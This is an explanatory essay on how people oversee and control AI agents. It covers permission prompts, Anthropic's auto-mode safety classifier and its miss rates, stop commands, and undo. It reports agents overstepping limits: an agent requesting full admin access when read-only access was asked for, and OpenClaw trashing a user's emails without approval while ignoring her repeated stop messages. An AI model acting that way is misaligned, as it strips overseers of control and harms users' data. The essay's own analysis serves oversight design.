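Experiments comparing the two approaches mostly favour keeping a person involved. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning trips, analysing tables, and writing related-work sections for research papers. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a workspace with a person, where both could send messages or change the work at any time. Users judged the collaborative result better than the autonomous one for 86% of the trips, 74% of the table analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

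These percentages leave out collaborations that failed to produce a result. The judges were also users, who may favour work they helped with. Still, it makes sense that trip planning benefited most. An agent can look up flights and museums, but only the traveller knows that they hate early mornings or can't manage stairs.

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) is an experimental agent that browses the web and lets the user revise its plan or take over the browser. In one test on general questions that require searching, reading files and several steps of reasoning, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% when paired with a simulated user, a program given extra information about the tasks.

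The improvement shows how much an agent can gain from someone who knows something it doesn't, but real people might not notice when the agent needs the information, or might explain it less clearly than the simulated user did. The agents in both studies are also old. Newer ones need less help with facts they can look up, so the advantage on questions like Microsoft's may have shrunk. But even a more capable agent still has to ask travellers about their preferences.

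Neither experiment measured control directly. A person can improve a result by answering one question at the start and still have no way to stop the agent when it books the wrong hotel. The studies support involving people, but they provide less evidence about which controls to give them.

### Why companies may still prefer replacement

A company can have reasons to replace a person with a machine even if the two would do better work together. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) described some of them in *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if its conversation passes for a human's. Brynjolfsson argued that the ambition to imitate humans leads researchers to build machines that substitute for them. As the substitutes improve, workers lose bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. If a machine instead helps people do things they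 couldn't do before, employers still need those people, who can insist on a share of the income it produces.

He thought that technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to choose systems that replace people. Taxes are one example. Two companies might each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both would pay tax on their profits, but only the first would also pay payroll tax and have workers who pay income tax. The government would therefore collect more in total from the first company and its workers, which makes replacing people relatively cheaper.

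Brynjolfsson expected both kinds of AI to bring large benefits, but he argued that replacing people's work can add only limited value. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure but no vaccines or aircraft. He expected far more value from machines that help people do new things.

His distinction is harder to apply to a particular product, because the same agent can help one person and replace another. A senior programmer who directs a coding agent may finish work that used to need two junior colleagues, which gives the senior more control over the project and leaves the juniors with none. If the company stops hiring juniors, it will have fewer people who learned to judge such code by writing it, and it will need them when the senior retires.

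## Approving an agent's actions

A programmer can direct a coding agent by approving its actions one at a time. Until August 2026, Claude Code worked this way by default. It showed a *permission prompt*, a request to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

The model first proposes a command. The software around the model checks whether the command is on a list of actions that need no permission, such as reading a file, or matches a rule the user has set. If it doesn't, the software shows the user the command and pauses the agent until they answer. The user can allow the command, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

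Approving each of an agent's actions appears to give the user full control. The user sees each action before it happens and can stop it, so there should be nothing to reverse. A refusal can also steer the agent. In an interview on Willison's blog, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team recalled that when the product first came out, she read every approval prompt extremely carefully, and often refused and asked whether the model had checked a particular file.

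When an agent asks for permission, the user's answer settles only the action on the screen. Suppose an agent adding gift cards to an online shop asks to change three files and then run the tests. All four requests are reasonable, but one line in the second file makes the cards expire after a year. The agent never asks whether they should expire. Other requests are hard to judge even with full attention. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not its contents.

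### Why people stop reading

People who answer many permission prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, an effect called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous commands will still approve 99.9% of them. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had set a rule that let it run any command without asking. Another 43% had allowed it to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.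 A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Many users had therefore given up most of the control the prompts were supposed to provide, though they could still interrupt the agent. Any replacement for the prompts has to be judged against what these users were doing, which was often no review at all.

### How auto mode decides

The classifier that checks actions for the user in *auto mode* is itself an AI model. As Anthropic described the design, reading and searching files skip this check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits with version control. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands and anything that touches the web or files elsewhere on the computer.

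The classifier checks each action in two stages. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the first pass flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It treats only what the user asked for as authorised, not what the agent chose on its own. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user.

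In one example from inside the company, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude requested a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the request because the role allowed far more than the person had asked for.

An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history of the code. People face the same difficulty when they delegate to each other,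 and Anthropic had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

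Only 143 testers refused it. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
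| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised this only to 89.6% (943 commands), partly because testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%).

This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way when working with a classifier. They might read prompts more carefully if the classifier removed nearly all the routine ones and left a few that mattered. Or they might pay less attention, as pilots and drivers do when automation is reliable. The study didn't test either possibility.

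Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, although testers who clicked without reading may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue is unlikely to explain why testers approved about 83% of them early on. Showing people fewer prompts might raise refusals back to about 17%, which is still poor.

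Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven such commands or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If the second is closer to the truth, some programmers would lose a reliable check by switching to auto mode. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

The planted commands also test only whether the classifier blocks what it should, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from different data.

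### Is auto mode safer?

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Someone protecting a customer database would probably read more carefully, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people who approve them inattentively, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a careful engineer working on a system they know.

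Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model then graded the harm. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those that used manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, these rates don't directly measure the safety of either mode.

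The comparison could be different across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the ones in auto mode, which are invented rates. Then 6.3% of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful ones, and 2.4% of the 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions would be 72. The real flagging rates may favour auto mode, but without them, nobody outside the company can work out how often each mode leads to harm. Users also choose their mode, perhaps according to the task. Since so many had written broad rules, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt.

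Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Its *Running auto mode in production* says that human review "becomes the bottleneck" in long sessions, and that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Auto mode may not be the cause, since the most enthusiastic teams may have switched first. The increase also doesn't show whether the changes were the right ones.

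Anthropic paid outside testers to look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on invented harmful actions, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in material the agent reads could turn it against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran with no permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

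Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main conclusion and agreed that asking people to approve an action every few steps won't keep them safe. He pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. That protection doesn't depend on a person or software recognising a bad command in time. Anthropic says its disadvantage is upkeep, because someone has to configure access for each new task.

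Auto mode is probably better at stopping destructive or unauthorised actions than permission prompts were, given how most people used them. But stopping such actions is only part of control. The edit that makes gift cards expire is inside the project folder, so under the published design the classifier never examines it, and wouldn't flag it as dangerous if it did. The user gets a working shop with a rule they didn't want, and has to discover the rule some other way.

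### From an option to the default

Users originally had to turn on auto mode themselves. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had set a different default kept it. Large organisations and customers using Claude through cloud services still had to opt in, but the company planned to change their default too. Anthropic still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage.

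On October 22 the company added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the same three plans. It noted that the data in the article covers only Claude Code. This limit matters because an agent's mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo in coding, where programmers can run tests, compare versions and restore old ones. Someone who lets an agent answer their email can't undo a message once it has been sent. The classifier may do just as well with email, but data on terminal commands isn't enough to establish that.

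### Do people read plans more closely?

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans. If so, a product could improve oversight by asking people to approve fewer, higher-level decisions.

Users could reject plans more often than prompts even if they were equally attentive to both. A plan contains many choices. If a user objected to each choice 3% of the time, the same rate as for prompts, they would object to at least one choice in a 16-choice plan 1 − 0.97^16 = 39% of the time. Users are also more likely to have preferences about what is in a plan, such as where to store customers' balances, than about a command, such as how to list the files in a folder. And a user loses little by rejecting a plan.

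In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan before it began, approve or correct each action as the agent proposed it, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans were deliberately chosen to contain a mistake, which can help show whether people approve an action because they agree with it or because they aren't paying attention.

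Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% of each group said they expected a correct result. In one task, the user wanted to make two currency transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left out a transaction. The tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan looks correct to anyone who has forgotten it.

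Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes improved the currency plan, and the share of correct results on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, partly because three of the plans were already perfect. On a simple task about setting an alarm, results were correct in 89% to 95% of cases without editing and in 75% to 82% with it.

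Approving each action didn't reliably help either. It made a significant difference on only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 23% of the people who could step in got a correct result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. On average across the six tasks, neither kind of involvement clearly improved the results, and He and colleagues found that both made the work more demanding.

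The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model would make few of these mistakes. But the experiment shows that people can actively edit a plan and still miss its errors. A 39% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that people are catching errors, and better evidence that plans let them say what they want. If the agent's plan includes "cards expire after one year", the shop's programmer can delete that line in a few seconds. No number of permission prompts would have made this as easy.

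### Stepping in instead of approving

Some users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when they think it is going wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this change in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

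The company interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people eventually changing a setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The data also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was starting about five a day and may have worked differently from the beginning.

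An intervention rate of 9% is still low. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps pass without intervening. An observer can't tell a user who watches closely and finds nothing to correct from one who isn't watching.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions into categories, and the researchers couldn't read them under privacy rules. Still, people seem to interrupt largely to redirect the work, which a classifier that blocks dangerous actions can't do for them. To redirect it, they need to see what Claude is doing, and that became harder when Claude Code hid the names of the files it was reading.

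Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of a sample of these stops, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. A question such as "Should gift cards expire?" lets the user make a decision without having to look for it. This depends on Claude identifying which choices the user would want to make, and Anthropic acknowledged that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

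The company argued from this evidence that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It proposed that regulators instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The experiment with the planted command supports the argument against requiring approvals. The proposed standard is harder to check, though, since a regulator can count approvals but can't easily tell whether a user would have noticed a problem.

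Interviews with developers suggest that constant monitoring is uncommon. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the results. Watching was the least common, and most developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked. One who had tried to redirect an agent midway found it better to stop and start again with a new prompt.

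The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was often little to watch. People who leave an agent running for hours may behave differently. But these developers put much of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, which a count of interruptions wouldn't include.

The developers took shortcuts when reviewing. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One read only the plan, not the steps in between, and objected to anything disagreeable in it. Reviewing this way could explain how a person might reject 39% of plans on grounds of taste, but it is risky because an agent can depart from a plan that its user liked. Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When the code was in an unfamiliar language, some simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature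 in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent produces. Reading the tests and then trusting them is clearly better than reading and trusting a plan, because tests show the developer specifically what the code must do, while a plan shows only what the agent intended.

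### Reviewing as a routine job

Developers eventually find out whether the code works. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of eight tutors who got no such feedback on their reviews. The tutors taught a university statistics course in which 159 students could get help from an AI learning assistant. Part of their job was to read anonymous records of the students' conversations with the assistant and write comments on how it should have behaved.

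The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. Their doubt was reasonable, because the researchers used their comments only once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. A tutor could therefore explain clearly what was wrong with an answer and see the same mistake again the following week.

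At the same time, the researchers changed the interface. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work less monotonous, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. They also welcomed feedback on their own comments and wanted it more often. But whether the reviews mattered still depended on what the lecturer did with them. The study covered only eight people and about three weeks on the new interface, which is too little data to estimate the size of these effects.

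Each answer to a permission prompt takes effect at once, but the user learns almost nothing from it. After 50 harmless commands, a user who read every one has seen the same results as a user who read none, and neither knows whether they would have caught a dangerous one. Faas and colleagues write that an approval step which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". That is slightly too strong, because about one tester in seven did refuse the planted command, but such a weak check gives users little reason to keep reading the commands.

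The tutors also contradicted one another, and one noticed that he had criticised the assistant for opposite faults in two conversations. Nobody had decided whether the assistant should give a struggling student a strong hint or let them work it out. The interface could have shown the tutors where they disagreed, but the teaching staff would still have had to choose what they wanted the assistant to do.

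## Stopping, taking over and undoing

Someone who sees an agent doing the wrong thing can type a message asking it to stop, or they can halt its *process*, the running program that calls the model and carries out its commands. They can then take over the task and reverse what the agent has already done. For example, if an agent renaming a family's holiday photos starts putting the wrong year on them, a parent might type "stop", close the program when that fails, rename the remaining photos by hand, and restore the old names of the four hundred the agent got wrong.

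Most people try asking first because the chat box is already in front of them, but it is less reliable than halting the process.

### Why asking is weaker than halting

In each round of an agent's work, the software sends the model the text of the job so far, the model writes a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the text. A typed "stop" is added to this text as another message. It has no effect until the software passes it to the model, which may happen only after a long command, or even the whole job, has finished. The model then has to act on the message instead of the original request, which is still in the text. Models usually do this, but they aren't guaranteed to.

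Halting the process ends the rounds regardless of what the model would have written next, so it works even if the model has misunderstood the job or is following instructions that someone hid in a web page.

Halting an agent doesn't recall network requests it has already sent. *Panic Stop*, documentation for the small agent project GoClaw, lists this as one limitation of the project's emergency stop. A payment order that reached the bank a second before the halt will still go through. Halting can also leave a job half done. If an agent has deleted a shop's old customer list but hasn't yet written the new one, stopping it then leaves the shop with neither.

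### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, used an agent called OpenClaw on her email. OpenClaw is open source, runs on the user's own computer (in her case a Mac mini) and takes instructions through chat apps. After it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

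The agent started clearing the inbox without asking. Willison reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent's commands between her messages. One command includes the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep, and another comment is about looping until everything old is gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the agent's processes there.

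The press reports are based on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that the story isn't real. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the agent acted and that it continued after she told it to stop, but they don't show why.

Yue's explanation was *compaction*. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the software replaces older text with a shorter summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, her weeks of testing on a toy inbox could never have revealed the fault, because that inbox was too small to cause compaction.

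She wasn't certain, though. When someone suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent later said it remembered her rule and had broken it, which doesn't fit her explanation. But the agent wrote this after she had asked about the rule, which put the rule back in its context, and a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way.

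Compaction also can't fully explain the second failure. It may have erased an instruction from the start of the job, but Yue sent "Do not do that" while the job was running. The software may have held her messages back while the agent was busy, or the model may have received them and carried on. RegDesk's *slash commands* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's command list, includes a setting for messages that arrive during a job, with modes called "steer", "interrupt", "followup" and "collect". The mode Yue's agent was in could have determined whether the model received her messages in time.

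Her instruction to wait for approval, like her requests to stop, depended on the model obeying it. The command list from April also includes a setting that makes OpenClaw ask before running commands, which can be set to "always". Software can enforce this kind of setting even if the model has lost the instruction. Giving the agent permission to read email but not move it would have been safer still.

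After the incident, the agent saved a rule about getting approval first to its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file survives compaction. The rule should last longer than a chat message, then, but it still works only if the model follows it.

### Stop words and stop commands

Yue could have halted the agent from her phone. A user told her that OpenClaw aborts its current task when it receives the single word "stop", and that she might have to send it several times if several tasks were waiting. PC Gamer noticed that she had tried several variations but had never sent the word alone.

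OpenClaw checks whether a message is a stop phrase before treating it as ordinary conversation. An older version recognised a few words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait". A change to the code, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added more, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The current list in OpenClaw's documentation also has "do not do that". Apart from capital letters, the last three phrases match the three messages Yue sent, so the developers probably had her case in mind.

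The longer list will help anyone who types one of those phrases. But the phrase must be the whole message, so "stop deleting my emails" would still go to the model as a request. The sender can't tell from the chat which message will halt the agent, and a frightened person shouldn't have to remember the right wording. A large stop button beside the text box would remove the problem. OpenClaw's control panel has one, but Yue was using a chat app.

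Other agents give each of these functions its own command. In Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, "/stop" kills all running background processes, "/steer" inserts a note while the agent is working, and "/queue" holds a message until the next turn. This is clearer if the user knows the commands. In aksika's *Mid-Run Steering*, which documents a smaller project, "/wait" passes on a note once the current action has finished, and the agent continues instead of waiting. In the older OpenClaw, typing "wait" by itself halted the agent.

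Even "/stop" may stop less than its user expects. According to All Things How, a site of computing guides, typing it in an OpenClaw chat ends the agent's current session, while a different command shuts down the underlying program. OpenClaw also ignores commands from people who aren't on its approved list. That keeps strangers from controlling the agent, but it might also have prevented Yue's partner or colleague from stopping it with another phone.

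### Correcting an agent in mid-task

People often want an agent to continue with a changed request, which only the model can do. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models' ability to do this on 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. They rewrote each task so that the first request was incomplete, contained a mistake or included a condition that the user later dropped. They sent the correction in a message when the agent had taken 60% of the steps it would have taken without interruption.

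The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, finished 55% of the tasks in which a message interrupted it to add a requirement. Without the message, it satisfied the full request in 13% of cases, and it usually failed because it hadn't been given the requirement. The three open models each finished less than a third of the tasks even with the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

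These figures don't show how many failures the interruption caused. The comparison runs never received the extra information, and a model that failed the corrected task might also have failed if it had received everything at the start. Zou and colleagues also split requests over several messages. Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three, since each message contained something it needed. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

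In one of their examples, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent might acknowledge the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful attempt, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route. A user who sees an acknowledgement therefore still has to check that the agent has changed what it is doing.

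The experiment didn't test whether agents obey a request to stop. It delivered every message between two actions, so no agent missed one while busy. Real products may do worse because of delays. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What happens before the halt

Take a hypothetical agent that permanently deletes one email every second. Its owner needs 30 seconds to notice and another 60 to reach the computer, so the agent performs 90 deletions before it halts. More generally:

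emails lost = actions per second × emails per action × seconds until the halt

Changing the design changes the damage, even with the same agent and the same owner:

| Design | Emails gone when the agent halts |
|---|---|
| One email per action, stop control at the computer | 90 |
| Stop control on the phone, reached in 5 seconds | 35 |
| Twenty emails per action, stop control at the computer | 1,800 |
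| Each deletion waits 60 seconds in a visible queue | 30 |
| The software pauses for approval after 25 deletions | 25 |
| Emails go to a trash folder | 90, all recoverable |

The delay works only if the owner can see the queue. In the table, the owner notices the planned deletions after 30 seconds, halts the agent after 90 and cancels the 60 deletions still waiting. If the queue is hidden, nothing looks wrong until the first email disappears after a minute. The owner then takes the usual 90 seconds to halt the agent, by which time 90 emails have gone, as many as without the delay.

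A limit of 25 emails per approval protects the owner even if they are asleep. But clearing 5,000 unwanted emails would then take 200 approvals, and by the end the owner may be approving without looking. A higher limit for newsletters and a lower one for messages from people would reduce the number of prompts. The limit also has to count emails rather than commands, because a single command containing a loop, like the one Yue's agent wrote, can trash a whole inbox.

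She messaged the agent for three minutes, asking it to explain itself or stop. At the invented rate of one email per second, it would have trashed 180 in that time, before she reached the computer.

### Pausing and taking over

Stopping a system completely can create a new danger. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a truck assistant that brakes to prevent collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, then switches it back on and signals to the driver that it is active again.

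He calls the property this button provides *intervenability*. An intervention, in his sense, temporarily changes what an automated system does without shutting it down or altering it permanently. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while children walk past, or take the wheel and finish parking by hand if the car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. Someone who has to make the same correction every day should have the system changed instead.

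Herrmann sets out seven requirements for an interface that supports this:

- People can easily get the information they need to decide whether to intervene and what the effects might be, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what.
- The controls are as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop.
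- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
- The system records interventions and their effects, so people can review them later and improve the system.
- People can choose among the kinds of intervention that suit the task, such as pausing it, correcting one case or changing a rule for a while.
- People can intervene separately in what the system senses, what it decides and what it does.

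Yue's phone didn't meet the third requirement for her, because she didn't know the word that would have worked. If an email agent wrongly classed a landlord's messages as advertising, the last requirement would let the user fix that classification and have the agent continue with the rest.

The requirements come from earlier design principles and worked examples. Herrmann notes that no empirical study has derived such requirements. He knows of no complete interface of this kind, only single features such as the party mode on a heating system. Such an interface is hard to test in a laboratory because people need it for rare problems that researchers can't easily predict or reproduce.

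Automatic resumption suits the truck because the road is more dangerous with the assistant off. It would have been wrong for Yue's agent, which would have started trashing emails again when the pause ended. After a misunderstanding, an agent should stay paused until the person corrects it.

Taking over also requires the person to know what state the work is in. A driver can see through the windscreen how far the car is from the kerb, but a programmer who halts an agent halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new database has to find out which records it has moved, whether any now exist twice, and whether the shop is still writing to the old database. A list of completed and remaining steps would save the programmer much of this work, but only if the software updates it from what has actually happened, rather than relying on the agent's original plan.

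At work, people may also hesitate to intervene if they expect to be blamed for it. In Herrmann's example, a worker receives an automatic instruction to replace a pump but suspects that the pump is fine. A button to reject the instruction is useless to a worker whose manager will punish them if the pump later fails.

### Checkpoints and undo

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the work at a particular moment. The software can store the old version of a file before an agent changes it, then restore that version if the user dislikes the result. Some products can also restore the conversation, which prevents the model from continuing as though the discarded changes still existed.

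Suppose the agent adding gift cards to the online shop takes 30 steps, and at step 12 it adds a rule that the cards expire. Going back to the checkpoint before step 12 removes the rule, but it also discards the 18 steps that followed. Version control can sometimes reverse only the unwanted change, if the later steps don't depend on it. If step 20 added an email reminding customers of the expiry date, the programmer has to remove that too.

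A checkpoint can restore only what it recorded. Software that saves the files an agent edits may miss files the agent deletes by running a command, and it may not save a database on another computer. Restoring an old file can also erase a colleague's later work on it. The saved copies need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them, since an agent that can overwrite a project's history can destroy the copies needed to recover it.

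Restoring a saved copy cannot undo some effects, such as an email that people have already read or a password posted publicly, which is no longer secret even after the agent deletes the post. The user can only limit the harm, for example by changing the password or asking for a refund of a mistaken payment. These remedies often depend on other people and leave part of the damage in place.

Designers can give users a chance to reverse such actions by delaying the permanent step. An email agent can write drafts for its user to send, and a payment agent can schedule a transfer for the next morning. Trash folders also provide a delay, normally 30 days in Gmail, and archiving a message only removes it from the inbox. LatestLY quotes Yue's agent as having "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", so she could probably have recovered most of them. If the agent had deleted them permanently,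 reaching the Mac mini would have saved only the messages that were left.

Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake. The shop's programmer can remove the expiry rule in a minute on the day the agent writes it. If nobody notices for a year, the first sign may be a customer at the checkout with an expired card. The shop can then restore the old code but still won't know how many other customers gave up without complaining.

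## Controls that have little effect, and what the law requires

People have only *apparent control* when a button or setting makes them feel in control but changes the outcome little or not at all. For example, an undo button looks the same whether or not the software has saved anything to restore. Some designers provide apparent control deliberately. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) mentions fake buttons at pedestrian crossings and fake "close door" buttons in lifts. Other controls do work, but more weakly or more briefly than their labels suggest.

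### How to tell whether a control is real

A control is real if using it changes the outcome in the direction the person intended, if they can tell that it has, and if their choice lasts until they change it. An office thermostat that isn't connected to the heating has no effect. A request to delete personal data may be carried out in full, but the person who made it can't see whether it was and has to trust the company. A phone setting that switches itself back on after every update works, but the phone's owner has to keep finding it and turning it off again.

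A control's effect is often the hardest part to judge, because many outcomes would change anyway. Suppose someone taps "not interested" under a cooking video and sees four cooking videos the next day instead of six. The tap may have removed two, or the app may have had fewer to offer. To find out, the person would need a second account with the same history but no tap. Without that comparison, they have little evidence beyond their own feeling of being in control.

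### Sliders that did nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested how far people can trust the feeling of control. They gave people a social media feed with a control setting that, for some, rearranged the posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, a random slider labelled "popularity" raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. People often blamed themselves when the posts didn't match what they had asked for.

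Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues later ran a larger version with 762 American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with a working slider, a random slider, a button that only swapped the top two threads, or no setting. This time a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the same scale. Further experiments with Twitter users also found only a small effect.

The earlier study may have exaggerated the effect because its feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, so even a random slider was useful to someone who didn't like the first ten. In the later study, people could keep scrolling, so they didn't need the slider to see new ones.

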